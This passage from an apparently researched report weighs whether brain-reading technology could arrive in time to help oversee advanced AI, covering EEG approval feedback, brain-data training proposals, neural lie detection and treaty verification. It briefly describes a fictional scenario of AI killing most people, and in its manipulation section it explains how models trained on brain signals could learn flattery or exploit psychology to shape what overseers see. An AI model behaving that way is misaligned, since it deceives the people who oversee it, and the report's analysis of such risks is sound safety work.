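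The measuring tools that Amodei expects AI to improve, such as neural probes and molecules that record when neurons fire, mostly work inside the brain. His essay therefore gives better support for expecting fast progress in implants than in scanning from outside the head. The "powerful AI" he describes is also more capable than the professional milestone requires, so the tenfold speed-up might start some years after that milestone.

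### A scenario in which AI comes first

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed fictional scenario of how AI could overtake neurotechnology. In it, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task by December. In one of the two endings, AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030, and robots then scan the victims' brains and store copies.

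The project also gave dates for individual technologies. In its timeline, brain uploading becomes an "emerging technology" in April 2028 and an "existing" one that October (Clark, 2025, *Brain uploading by October 2028?*). Uploading, also called brain emulation, should be much harder than transcribing silent speech. So if the dates were right, Level 3 would probably be possible by late 2028 too, but AI would still have arrived first, by up to ten months.

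These dates are second-hand and much earlier than other estimates. Amodei thinks uploading will probably take more than ten years even with powerful AI, and Sandberg's median, which assumes no such help, is 2064. The scenario also limits how much extra intelligence can do. In September 2027 its leading company runs 300,000 AI researchers at about 50 times human speed, equivalent to some 15 million people, but its research goes only 50 times as fast because there aren't enough chips for the experiments. In the scenario, new medicines still move through the US regulator at an "excruciatingly slow" speed.

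The writers also later added a note explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year for superhuman AI and that their medians were somewhat later. The scenario illustrates the early timeline, in which neurotechnology advances very quickly but still comes too late to help people oversee the AI that produced it. That prospect has changed some minds within the field. A brain-emulation researcher writing in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* took up the work mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI, but is now less certain that it will help because AI is developing so quickly.

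### Which input matters most

To compare the inputs fairly, we can halve and double each one while keeping the others fixed. We start from the middle timeline with constant yearly chances, where Level 3 has a 32% chance of being in use first.

| Input | Starting value | Result if halved | Result if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for AI | 14 years | 16% | 52% |
| Wait for brain reading | 20 years | 46% | 20% |
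| Deployment lag | 5 years | 36% | 25% |

The wait for AI matters most, both because it enters the formula twice and because forecasters disagree widely about it. A longer wait gives researchers more time to reach Level 3 and makes AI less likely to arrive during the lag. Moving from the early timeline's median to the late one's raises the result from 2% to 54%, while lengthening the lag from 2 years to 20, its full estimated range, lowers it only from 37% to 15%.

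If the early AI timeline is right, better forecasts of brain reading hardly matter. Even if the median wait for Level 3 were five years, it would have a 5% chance of being in use before AI. The brain-reading estimate is worth refining only if AI is likely to take a decade or more.

Governments could also deliberately delay AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for an international deal to spread the path to superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year. Suppose all nine extra years fell before the professional milestone, and the median wait for AI would otherwise be five years. The delay would cover the five-year lag and give brain reading a four-year head start, raising its chance of being in use first from 10% to 30%. Doubling the speed of brain-reading research would raise it only to 17%. With a 14-year wait for AI, the two measures would give similar chances, 49%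 for the delay and 46% for the faster research.

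## What the timing means for using brain signals to guide AI

The only kind of brain feedback likely to be ready in time to guide advanced AI is the simplest, a device that detects whether someone approves of an AI's answer. Laboratory EEG can nearly do this already, although having people press a button works better. More ambitious proposals would use brain signals to get information that people can't easily put into words, and the technology for this has at best an even chance of arriving in time.

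### Three ways to use the signal

AI safety researchers have discussed three main ways to use brain recordings in training.

The first is imitation. Developers already train language models to predict what people write. They could also train a model to predict the writer's brain activity, so that it has to learn something about the thinking behind the words. Or they could give the model the brain recording as an extra input and train it to predict only the words, though the model would then have to work without recordings once people were using it. The hope is that a model that thinks more like a person will behave more predictably in unfamiliar situations.

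Brain signals could also add detail to people's judgments of AI output. In a method called debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner. A brain recording might show how strongly the person agreed, or which sentence made them doubtful. Researchers would first have to work out which patterns of brain activity go with which reactions.

The third use is value learning, in which an AI system infers what people want by observing their behaviour. The same behaviour can fit many different values. Someone who stays late at work may love the job or be afraid of losing it. Brain data could rule out some explanations, even if no part of the brain stores a list of the person's values.

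The table gives the lowest level of brain reading that each use needs and the chance that this level is in use before the research milestone, when AI does most AI research. The chances come from the simple formula in the previous section. For Level 4, they assume a median wait of 30 years and a deployment lag of ten years, which are guesses between the figures for Levels 3 and 5.

| Use | Level needed | Early AI timeline | Middle | Late |
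|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting approval or a noticed error | 1 | 6% | 64% | 85% |
| Imitating reasoning that people can put into words | 3 | Under 1% | 21% | 49% |
| Imitating unworded thought, or learning values | 4 | Under 1% | 11% | 36% |

Imitation might be possible before Level 3, because a model can learn from raw recordings without a decoder. Some researchers have already tried this with today's scanners. But if the best decoders can't recover a silent sentence from a recording, a model probably can't learn much from it about the reasoning in that sentence.

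### Experiments with approval signals

Thorsten Zander, a professor at Brandenburg University of Technology, coined the term "passive brain-computer interface" for a device that detects a person's mental state without any effort from them. In the Foresight Institute's podcast episode *Teaching AI empathy using brain signals*, he argues that continuous feedback from such devices could train AI much better than ratings do, and that they may be the most concrete path to solving the alignment problem. Zander also co-founded a company that develops these devices, and Germany's cybersecurity agency has put €30 million into the research.

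Most experiments use the error-related potential, the voltage the brain produces after a person notices a mistake. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this response is appealing because it is automatic, so a person can give feedback without stopping to press anything.

*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) used this signal to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. The arm learned by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and repeats those that earn a high score, or reward. A decoder estimated the probability that a person had seen an error, and the arm received one minus that probability as part of its reward. Kim tested the decoder on people whose recordings it had not been trained on, and it was right 70% to 90% of the time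 for most of the 12 people.

Late in training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time with the brain signal. It never succeeded when it was rewarded only for finishing the task and penalised for collisions. With a detailed, hand-written reward for staying close to a good path, it succeeded 54% of the time.

However, the EEG that Kim replayed came from an earlier experiment in which the 12 people had watched a real robot, not this simulated arm. To play an "error" recording at the right moment, the simulation presumably needed its own way to detect a bad move. The experiment therefore shows that an arm can learn from a signal this noisy, but not that people's brains supplied information the software lacked.

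The gains also vary a lot. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a similar arm succeeded 22% of the time without brain signals and 37% of the time with the best weighting of them. When the signals were weighted more heavily, success fell to 14%. In Kim's study, the heaviest weighting worked best. The spread between runs was as large as most of these averages, so neither result reliably shows how much weight the signals should get.

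In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) came closer to the feedback that language model developers use. Ten people wearing 64-electrode caps each judged 130 AI-generated pictures. They read a prompt for five seconds, looked at the picture for three, and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. They then judged it again, and the researchers discarded trials in which the two answers differed. The best decoder predicted the answer correctly 80.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

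The researchers then used the decoder to improve pictures. When the decoder detected dissatisfaction, a language model criticised the picture and rewrote the prompt, and the image generator made a new picture. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of pictures that people found satisfactory rose from 65% to 92%.

That improvement is weak evidence for the value of the brain signal, because it was measured against the generator's first attempt. The EEG signal only determined whether the system tried again. The language model could see the prompt and the picture, so it might have improved the results just as much by always rewriting the prompt. A fair test would compare the EEG signal with a button press, a random decision, and software that judges the picture without brain data.

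The decoder that scored 80.7% also relied on the button press for timing. It used the two seconds of EEG that ended 0.3 seconds before the press, which excluded most of the brain activity involved in moving the finger. In ordinary use, either the person presses a button, which already gives the answer, or the decoder has to find the right moment itself. Discarding inconsistent answers also removed the cases in which people were unsure, which are probably the hardest to decode.

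Even so, these results support a fairly early date for Level 1, which requires 80% accuracy with a wearable device and ten minutes of calibration. Zhang, Shen and colleagues reached that accuracy with laboratory equipment and a session of about 90 minutes, and Kim's decoder needed no calibration for a new person. Nobody has yet combined that accuracy with calibration-free decoding in a wearable device.

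### How much information the signal adds

We can measure the value of a signal in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a decoder gives the right answer with probability p, each judgement supplies

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

At 80.7% accuracy, each judgement provides 0.29 bits. The table shows how much information a person could supply in half an hour by each method. The first three rows assume one judgement every 28 seconds, the pace of the picture experiment. The typing figure assumes 40 words a minute and one bit per character, a common estimate for English. The speech and fMRI rates come from Mineault and colleagues, who collected published figures for many kinds of brain recording.

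| Source | Bits in 30 minutes |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction decoded from EEG | 19 |
| Satisfied or unsatisfied, by button | Up to 64 |
| A rating from 1 to 10 | Up to 210 |
| fMRI, best reported text decoding | 12,500 |
| Typed comments | 7,000 |
| Speech | 70,000 |

These are upper limits on usefulness, since much of what people type or say has no bearing on whether an answer is good. But even if only 1% of the typed information were relevant, that would still be more than three times as much as the EEG provides.

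The fMRI figure is less impressive than it looks, because decoding text from fMRI has mostly meant recovering what people were hearing, which an overseer already knows. The scanning is also expensive. At the $1,093 an hour that Banville and colleagues gave for 7-tesla scanning, 25,000 bits an hour works out at about 23 bits per dollar, while someone paid $30 an hour to talk would supply about 4,700. Some EEG systems reach 17 bits a second, but their users are in effect typing, spelling out words by staring at flickering symbols.

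The value of brain feedback depends mostly on how much the signal adds to the rating a person also gives. If the decoder only predicts which button the person will press, it adds nothing. It can help only when the rating is wrong and the brain signal is right. Suppose ratings match the person's considered judgement 90% of the time, the brain signal matches it 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The rating alone supplies 0.53 bits and the two together supply 0.64, so the brain signal adds about 0.1 bits. A second rater as good as the first would add 0.21 bits.

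Even this is optimistic, because the errors are usually related: an answer that fools the rater produces no error signal either.

Brain signals might do better at locating the problem in a long answer. Suppose a rater reads 20 sentences, notices an error in about one of them, and wears a device that is right about each sentence 80% of the time. Because errors are rare, the device gives only 0.06 bits per sentence, or about 1.1 bits for the whole answer, and about five out of six alarms are false. Clicking on the bad sentence gives 4.3 bits and takes a second or two.

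Mineault and colleagues conclude that brain data is worth collecting when it costs less per bit than behavioural data, or when behaviour can't reveal the information at all. Brain data is a long way from being cheaper, so the case for brain feedback depends on information that behaviour can't reveal, including moral intuitions, hesitation, and skills that people can't explain.

### Training a model on moral judgements

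*Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho et al., 2024) tested one of these directly. It trained four small language models to predict brain activity from the text of short stories about harmful, disgusting or neutral actions. The activity came from existing fMRI recordings of people who read the stories and then rated how wrong each action was. The recordings had been reduced to activity in 1,024 brain regions.

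They then tested whether this improved the models' scores on ETHICS, a set of questions about whether everyday actions are morally acceptable. All the models were trained on ETHICS examples, and some were also trained on the brain data.

| Model | Trained on ETHICS only | Trained on ETHICS and fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| BERT-large | 59.2% | 62.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% | 80.6% |
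| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% | 52.9% |

Two models did slightly better with the brain data, one did slightly worse and one did much worse. Scores varied so much between training runs that the small differences are not meaningful. BERT-large's scores, for example, ranged from about 44% to 79% without brain data. After 450 rounds of training, the team found no consistent benefit.

Moral knowledge may have failed to transfer because the models hardly learned the brain data. The team measured how well each model's internal activity predicted brain activity for stories the model hadn't seen. For DeBERTa, the correlation was 0.271 before training and 0.273 afterwards, and for the other two models tested it fell slightly. Predictions were no better for regions involved in moral reasoning than for visual regions, which served as a control. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model that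 did learn to predict brain activity related to moral reasoning would make better moral judgements.

The test was also small. The largest model had 864 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards. Mineault and colleagues suggest that there was too little data, and recommend recording a few people for tens or ideally hundreds of hours each. They also describe a more encouraging experiment, in which Moussa and colleagues trained speech models on fMRI from people listening to stories. The models improved at recognising speech and at other tasks that depend on meaning, so brain recordings can improve a model, at least on language.

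A better moral experiment could copy the design of *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), which compares three versions of a language model. One is trained to predict brain recordings better, another is trained to predict them worse, and a third keeps its original ability as a control. If researchers did the same with brain recordings related to moral judgement, they could much more easily attribute a difference in moral judgement between the versions to the brain data.

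Any such experiment should also compare brain data with ordinary answers. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) trained language models on 3,960 decisions that people had made about which patient should receive a transplant, and the models became substantially better at predicting people's choices. They also began to express indecision, which none of them had done before. Brain recordings are supposed to reveal hesitation, but these models learned some of it from people's answers. The remaining argument for brain data is that a model can match people's decisions for the wrong reasons and then fail in unfamiliar cases.

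### Reading values from the brain

Even with a good scanner, value learning requires a way to infer values from the recordings. Mineault and colleagues discuss inferring the brain's reward function, the rule by which it scores outcomes as good or bad. Neuroscientists know a lot about how the brain learns from rewards such as food, but much less about social rewards such as affection and recognition. The reward function also changes. Water is very rewarding when someone is thirsty but not after they have drunk plenty, and people's priorities shift as they age.

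Comparing brains with AI models hasn't settled what the brain optimizes for. A language model trained to predict the next word and another trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting the brain activity of people listening to podcasts. Scores for how closely vision models match the brain also stayed flat for about six years.

Even a complete account of the brain's rewards would include some that nobody wants in an AI system. Mineault and colleagues suggest screening out aggression and the desire for power. That is sensible, but the people doing the screening couldn't decide what to keep from brain data alone. The Level 4 odds in the table above are therefore probably too high for value learning, which needs both the scanner and the theory.

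### Donoso's two training methods

*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) has the most detailed plan for adding brain data to the training of large models. Donoso argues that everything people write or say starts in the brain, so brain recordings could include things that never reach the page, such as alternatives the writer considered and rejected. The paper is theoretical, and Donoso works for a neurotechnology company.

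The first method, reinforcement learning from human brain, adds a term to the score that developers already use to train models on human preferences:

score = predicted rating + α × brain value signal − β × change from the original model.

The brain value signal measures activity in regions that respond to how good something seems. α sets how much this signal counts, and the last term stops the model from drifting too far to get a high score. The second method, chain of thought from human brain, applies to reasoning. People in a scanner work through a problem one step at a time, and the model loses points for steps that produce signs of doubt in their brains. It could then learn to back up and try another approach.

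Donoso points out that raters are already expensive, so adding EEG to their sessions would cost little more. But several regions on Donoso's list, such as the ventral striatum and the amygdala, lie deep in the brain, where EEG picks up very little. fMRI can measure their activity, but raters would have to work inside a scanner. A region's activity can also be hard to interpret, because the same region may respond to reward, surprise and effort.

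A model in training produces far more answers than anyone could read in a scanner. Donoso therefore proposes training a second model to predict the brain signal for answers that nobody has seen, perhaps starting with artificial recordings generated by existing models of the brain. These would be a cheap way to test the software, but they can't add any information about people's values that was missing from the real recordings.

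The reasoning method would be slower to develop because it needs new recordings of people solving problems. Hard problems can take days, but a scanning session lasts an hour or two, so it is unclear whether lessons from short puzzles would carry over to harder problems. AI systems are also improving quickly at reasoning without any brain data. By the time enough recordings exist, people's doubts might no longer be a useful guide to which steps are wrong.

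### What a five-year plan could include

Burns's talk for the Foresight Institute, *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety*, covers what brain-computer interfaces could do for AI safety within five years, including real-time oversight and faster intervention. The five years are a planning period, not a prediction that the technology will be ready by then.

Within five years of the end of 2026, Level 1 has about a 70% chance of being demonstrated and a 50% chance of being in use, assuming a three-year wait for the demonstration and a two-year lag before use. Level 3 has a 16% chance of being demonstrated in that time if its yearly chance is constant, but only 3% under the three-part model. It would not yet be in use, because its assumed lag is five years. A realistic five-year plan would therefore be limited to detecting approval, errors the person notices and general states such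 as fatigue.

Fatigue may be the most practical of these. A headset that shows when raters have stopped paying attention could help a company decide which ratings to trust, without having to detect what raters think of each answer. The company could instead shorten their shifts and include some questions with known answers.

Faster intervention is less promising. A headset that picks up the brain's error signal might stop an AI system a fraction of a second before the person could press a button. That could matter for a robot arm, but it would matter much less for an AI agent that has been writing code for hours, because finding the mistake takes much longer than pressing the button.

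### Is it only a faster keyboard?

*Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, by the blogger niplav, argues that brain-computer interfaces mostly let people do faster what they could already do with a keyboard. If an interface makes overseers twice as effective, the advantage disappears once AI systems become twice as capable. If the difficulty of oversight grew as fast as METR's time horizons, that advantage would last less than four months.

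This is a strong argument against using brain signals to speed up ratings, since the bit counts above suggest that current signals provide less than a twofold gain. The argument is weaker against the more ambitious proposals, which aim to collect information that people couldn't provide by typing, however much they typed. A one-time improvement could also have lasting effects if it gave a model better values and that model then helped train its successors. But the more ambitious proposals need Level 3 or 4, so they are the least likely to be ready.

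niplav also asks whether the same effort would achieve more elsewhere, for example in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. After collecting the arguments on both sides, niplav remained sceptical but raised the estimated value of research on brain interfaces by about half.

*WBE and DRL* is more enthusiastic about training AI on brain data, especially for things that are hard to label, such as moral judgements and feelings of fairness. But it also says that a simpler method with much more ordinary data would probably work better in most cases. Cheaper ways to measure approval include ten-point scales, second raters and asking people to mark the sentence that bothered them. Companies could also track eye movements or how long people hesitate before answering. A brain signal has to work better than all of these, and the experiments so far haven't compared it with any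 of them.

### The risk of manipulation

An AI system trained to produce a certain brain response will learn to do whatever produces it. If flattery sets off the same signal as a good answer, training will reward flattery. Ordinary ratings have this problem too, but a rater who notices the flattery can mark the answer down. Brain signals are convenient because they are automatic, but that also means the rater can't correct them in this way.

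Collecting more data doesn't fix this. Averaging thousands of judgements cancels out random errors in the decoder, but if people's brains consistently respond more to vivid answers than to accurate ones, the average will still be higher for vivid answers. The predictor in Donoso's plan makes the problem worse because it models human reactions, so the AI system can test millions of answers on it without anyone seeing them.

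*Teaching AI empathy using brain signals* raises a similar danger outside AI training, where social networks could use people's unconscious reactions to shift their political opinions. The episode suggests that regulation alone is unlikely to prevent this. niplav adds that a device that only reads the brain at least gives an AI system no direct way to control the brain. But the system could still learn more about human psychology and use that to choose what to show its overseers.

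Developers could reduce the risk by keeping brain signals out of the reward and using them only as a check. For example, if a new model got higher ratings but its answers produced more signs of doubt in raters' brains, researchers could look into why. This works only if they don't keep adjusting the model until the signs of doubt go away, which would amount to training on the signal. Developers could also ask raters to reconsider their ratings a day later, and give the later judgement priority over both the first rating and the brain response.

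The danger is limited at Level 1, because a 0.3-bit signal gives an AI system little information that it couldn't get from ratings. With a Level 4 system, an AI could learn which arguments change people's minds before those people have put their reasons into words. Developers would need much stronger safeguards before training on that kind of data.

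## What the timing means for scanning the people who build and govern AI

Neural lie detection is the form of brain-based oversight least likely to be ready before advanced AI. Even in the late AI timeline, Level 5 (hidden belief) has only a 28% chance of being in use by the professional milestone, the deadline for scanning political leaders. The deadline for scanning AI developers is the research milestone, and the same formula gives chances of under 1%, 4% and 23% in the three timelines. Tests of whether someone recognises a particular secret are much closer to working, but they can't do most of what the proposals require.

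### Where the proposals come from

The idea grew out of arms control. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) compared controlling advanced AI with controlling nuclear weapons, and reportedly suggested lie detection as a way to check that countries were keeping an agreement.

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) explained why such checks would be hard. A country with a lead of a few months could let its AI systems design their successors and end up many technological generations ahead. That gives every country a reason both to race and to want a treaty. An AI treaty would be harder to verify than a nuclear one, because nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, specialised equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers. Verification would therefore take "incredibly intrusive monitoring of scientific personnel and computers" in every participating country.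 Punishing a country after it cheated might not work, because by then it could be strong enough to ignore sanctions.

Lie detection could be used to monitor the people who build and govern AI. In one version, the American and Chinese leaders would each have a brain scan to prove that they were telling the truth about an AI treaty.

*Cause Area* applies the same idea to trade. If accurate lie detection existed, the companies that control the chips needed for AGI could sell only to customers who had used neurotechnology to verify their commitment not to build certain risky systems. Cvitkovic says this may sound draconian but doesn't require coercion. That claim is less convincing if a handful of firms supply nearly all the advanced chips, because a company that refused the scan would have to leave the industry. Other proposals would require a scan for anyone taking a powerful post, to check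 that they intend to do what they say.

These proposals all depend on people's intentions, and a scan can at most show what someone intends that day. A president could sign a treaty sincerely and break it two years later, when a rival seemed to be pulling ahead. A leader would also pass the scan if their staff had hidden a project from them. *fMRI and Lie Detection* makes a similar point about witnesses: someone who says something false because of a faulty memory may show no brain activity associated with deception. Treaty partners would learn more by regularly scanning the officials who would have to know about any violation, and asking them whether their country had broken the rules since the last scan.

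### Two kinds of test

Without equipment, people can tell lies from truths about 54% of the time, according to *Influence of Stimulus Layout and Social Presence on Deception-Related Eye Movements*. The comparison question test, the usual kind of polygraph examination, is meant to improve on this by comparing the body's reactions to questions about the matter under investigation with its reactions to other questions, but an honest person frightened by the accusation can appear to be lying.

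The concealed information test measures recognition instead. If the murder weapon was a gun, the examiner might show a gun along with a knife, a rope, a hammer and an axe. Only someone who knows about the crime should react more strongly to the gun. An innocent person has a 1 in 5 chance of reacting most strongly to the gun, but only a 1 in 625 chance of reacting most strongly to the correct item on each of four such questions. *Eye see through you! Eye tracking unmasks concealed face recognition despite countermeasures* reports that examiners in Japan conduct about 5,000 of these tests a year, using measures such as skin conductance. In one field report, they implicated no innocent people.

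Researchers have tried both approaches with brain scanners. *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* describes using fMRI to find signs of familiarity, for example with a photograph of a crime scene, and to find the mental conflict that arises when someone holds back the truth to lie.

A recognition test would suit an inspector who had discovered a hidden data centre and wanted to know which officials knew about it. The inspector could show each official its location along with four others. The test works only if the location hasn't leaked, since an honest official who had read about it would react too. The test can't check a promise not to build something, because such a promise contains no secret detail to recognise.

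### What the experiments found

Most reported laboratory accuracies for brain-scan lie detection are roughly 75% to 90%. *Integrating Brain Science and Law* notes that fMRI studies often claim 90% or more, but test willing and fairly relaxed people under controlled conditions. In *2 Simple Mental Tricks Helped Liars Beat a Brain-Scanning Lie Detector Test*, Betuel quotes the neuroscientist Giorgio Ganis, who put laboratory accuracy in the high 80s. Ganis added that fMRI was not reliably better than much cheaper measures such as skin conductance.

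In many of these experiments, the researchers tell people when to lie. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* points out that these volunteers gain nothing from lying and don't have to decide whether to be honest, so their brains may behave differently from those of people who lie for their own reasons.

In *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) analyzed data from 33 volunteers who chose whether to lie in a game played in an fMRI scanner. In each round, the volunteer saw two ways of dividing some money and told another player which one would earn that player more. The other player couldn't see the options, so a lie could get the volunteer $10 instead of $7. The researchers trained a decoder on 32 of the volunteers and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each person. The decoder therefore needed no training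 data from the person it was testing, which is one of the requirements for Level 5.

The decoder distinguished a scan averaged over a person's lies from one averaged over their truthful messages for 26 of the 33 people (78.8%). A real examiner wouldn't have lies and truths already sorted for averaging. On single choices, the decoder scored a random lie higher than a random truth only 56.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

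The decoder also picked up selfish choices that involved no lying. In a second game with the same payoffs, volunteers sent messages like "I prefer that you choose option A", which can't mislead anyone about who earns more. The decoder could tell selfish choices from generous ones in this game nearly as well as it had told lies from truths (69.7% of the time with averaged scans). Much of its success at detecting lies probably came from signals of self-interest, or of discomfort about breaking a social norm.

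Lee and colleagues then adjusted the decoder so that it no longer responded to selfishness in the second game. It still scored 56.0% at telling lies from truths, but only 53.3% at telling lies from selfish choices that involved no lie. That is statistically better than chance, so the scans probably contain something more specific to lying, but the signal is far too weak to judge one person's answer. Most earlier studies had no control that would reveal the same problem.

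EEG results from 2026 are no more encouraging for tests of individuals. PsyPost's *Brain signals can reveal when a person is preparing* describes an experiment in which volunteers received a cue to lie or tell the truth when answering the next question. Brain signals linked to attention and preparation were stronger after a cue to lie. But only a quarter of the cues were for lying, and people tend to react more strongly to rare events, which may explain part of the difference.

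*Multimodal detection of concealed information* (2026) tested recognition by showing volunteers a rapid stream of faces that sometimes included one of their parents. Averaged across the group, two EEG measures and two measures of pupil size all detected the familiar face. Detection in individuals varied by measure, and combining all four didn't substantially improve it. A parent's face is among the most familiar images a person can see, so an official's memory of a document would probably be harder to detect.

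Cheap headsets do even worse. On LieWaves, a public set of recordings from 27 people wearing a five-channel consumer headset, a decoder correctly classified 66.7% of sessions from people outside its training data.

### People who try to beat the test

Ganis asked 20 volunteers to conceal a number they had seen earlier and taught them simple mental strategies for hiding that they recognised it. Betuel reports that the strategies cut the test's accuracy by 20%. The drop was statistically significant when the researchers analysed selected brain regions, but not when they analysed the whole brain, where accuracy was fairly low even without the strategies.

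*The effect of mental countermeasures* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found a more robust signal. It studied an EEG test that gives people feedback on how well they are hiding what they know. Mental strategies weakened the usual P300 response to the item a person recognised, but scores based on the response to the feedback were still higher for someone with concealed knowledge than for someone without it 86% of the time.

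This suggests that better test design can defeat some countermeasures. But the volunteers had only brief training. A government preparing its leader for a treaty scan could spend years looking for a way to suppress the feedback response too. Anyone who claims to have reached Level 5 should have to test the system on people who know how it works and have practised against it.

### What 90% accuracy would mean

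Suppose the 1,000 people in the earlier example, 10 of whom have something serious to hide, work for an AI company whose lie detector catches 90% of liars and clears 90% of honest people. That accuracy is better than most of the evidence supports, but well short of the Level 5 limit of 1% false alarms. The detector would catch 9 of the 10 but also flag 99 of the 990 honest employees, so only 9 of its 108 flags, about 8%, would be correct.

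A detector that matched the single-choice result from Lee and colleagues would do much worse. If the scores for lies and truths follow bell curves of equal width, that result, 56.6%, corresponds to being right about 55% of the time. The detector would catch five or six of the 10 liars and flag about 450 honest people.

Repeating the test helps only if its errors in one round are unrelated to its errors in the next. In that case, a second round on the 108 flagged people would again flag about 8 liars and 10 honest employees. In practice, an honest person who gets anxious about the questions would probably fail again, and a liar who had learned to beat the test would keep beating it.

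The detector might still be useful for choosing whom to investigate, since it narrows 1,000 people to 108 while missing only one liar. The company would need to treat a flag as a reason to check someone's access records, not as grounds for dismissal.

The numbers look very different for a treaty, because the chance that a rival leader is lying may be much higher than 1%.

| Share lying before the test | Flagged people who are lying | Cleared people who are lying |
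|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |

If a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is insincere, a passed test reduces that to 10%. This is the best case for scanning leaders, and it depends on the detector still catching 90% of liars who have prepared. If preparation cut the detection rate to 60%, a passed test would leave a 31% chance of insincerity. A government that didn't know about the preparation would still believe the chance was 10%, and might disarm on that basis.

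### Why better text decoders won't become lie detectors

A decoder that can transcribe silent speech accurately would not be enough for lie detection. Today's decoders need hours of training recordings, which a person with a secret could refuse to supply. Other obstacles would remain even if calibration became much shorter.

A transcript of silent speech contains the words someone says in their head, and those words may be a lie. If an official silently rehearsed the false claim "we have no secret data centre", even a perfectly accurate decoder would transcribe the lie. People also aren't thinking about most of what they believe at any given moment, so a decoder that reads current brain activity would miss those beliefs unless a question brought them to mind.

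Lie detectors are also hard to train. Researchers need many examples of real, consequential lies that they know to be lies, and few people will supply them.

A good enough text decoder might catch the true answer to a question if the question made a person think of it before they could suppress it. An interrogator could ask how many chips were at a hidden site and look for a number in the decoded text. But nobody has shown this with an unwilling person, and even the implants in Kunz and colleagues' study produced mostly gibberish when people thought freely. The decoder would also need to distinguish the true answer from any others that came to mind.

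### Would it help dictators most?

*Don't build mindreading* argues that people working willingly with friends would gain little from using the technology to detect disloyalty, whereas a dictator's survival can depend on detecting it. Revolts succeed when many people discover at once that others share their doubts, and a ruler who could detect doubts as they formed could remove people before they found each other. The essay also points to Oskar Schindler, who saved over 1,000 Jews during the Holocaust by repeatedly lying to Nazi officials. Promising to use the technology only for good purposes wouldn't prevent dictators from misusing it, because the trained staff, data sets and supply chains would help others to build it.

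Decker adds that a dictator would only need to scan the security forces, not the public, because regimes usually survive protests as long as those forces are willing to shoot. Rulers now guard against coups by having officials watch one another, which is costly and imperfect. A loyalty scan could replace much of this monitoring. The United States already gives polygraph tests to people in some sensitive posts, and Decker thinks it is fortunate that the tests don't work.

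The arithmetic above makes this objection stronger. A company can't decently dismiss 108 employees to get rid of 9 liars, but a dictator with 10 plotters among 1,000 officers might willingly do the same. A detector could therefore be accurate enough for a purge years before it is accurate enough for a treaty or a fair hiring decision. Dictators could also intimidate people with a scanner that didn't work at all, as long as the officers believed it did.

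Defenders reply that the public could use scans to check the powerful, for example by requiring candidates for high office to answer questions about corruption. This would be valuable, but the people in power would decide whether to allow it. They could refuse on the grounds that a scan might expose state secrets, or insist on a device that their own staff had calibrated. Institutions that adopted scans might well choose questions that test obedience.

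A second reply is to develop lie detection but not general mind reading. A reader responding to Decker argues that lie detection with consent or a warrant could free innocent prisoners and help people without power or connections prove their honesty. It would also avoid another of Decker's worries, that democracies would start punishing people for passing thoughts. But a regime could still use lie detection to ask people "Are you loyal to the leader?", because limiting the technology to yes-or-no answers doesn't limit who asks the questions.

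The same reader doubts that dictators would care much about accurate lie detection, since they can already coerce people without it. That seems right about ordinary dissidents, whom a regime can arrest on suspicion, but it is less persuasive about generals, because a ruler can't arrest all of them and needs to know which to trust.

### What the law allows

American courts have kept fMRI lie detection out of trials mainly because it is unreliable, so their rulings would offer less protection against a detector that worked. Farah (2014) counted at least three attempts to introduce this evidence since 2010. In September 2012, a federal appeals court upheld its exclusion from the fraud case *United States v. Semrau*. A month earlier, a Maryland judge had excluded it from the murder trial of Gary Smith, even though the scan might have helped the defendant.

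Employment law is more relevant to AI companies. The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring lie detector tests, and its definition of a lie detector probably covers brain scanners. It exempts government employers, so officials have less protection than engineers. Constitutional limits on searches and forced testimony may also apply, but courts haven't settled whether a brain scan counts as testimony.

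In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which calls on governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought. In *Neurotechnology and the Governance of the Mind*, published by the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator, the human-rights researcher Timo Istace says the time is ripe for "reflecting on concrete legal strategies", which suggests that much of the legal protection still has to be written. A treaty that required leaders to take brain scans would need its own rules about who could ask what, and none of these measures would stop a dictator from scanning the army.

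### Inspecting chips instead of people

Governments can verify an AI treaty without waiting for brain reading. Shulman and Armstrong worried that AI research left few physical traces, but training a leading model now takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors could track the chips, measure how much power a data centre uses and audit what its computers do.

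One design for such audits places equipment at the edge of a data centre to record a digital fingerprint of everything that leaves. Inspectors later pick outputs at random, and the operator reruns each calculation in a sealed room to show that it was allowed and that it produces the same fingerprint. If a share p of the work breaks the treaty, the chance that n random checks all miss it is

(1 − p)^n.

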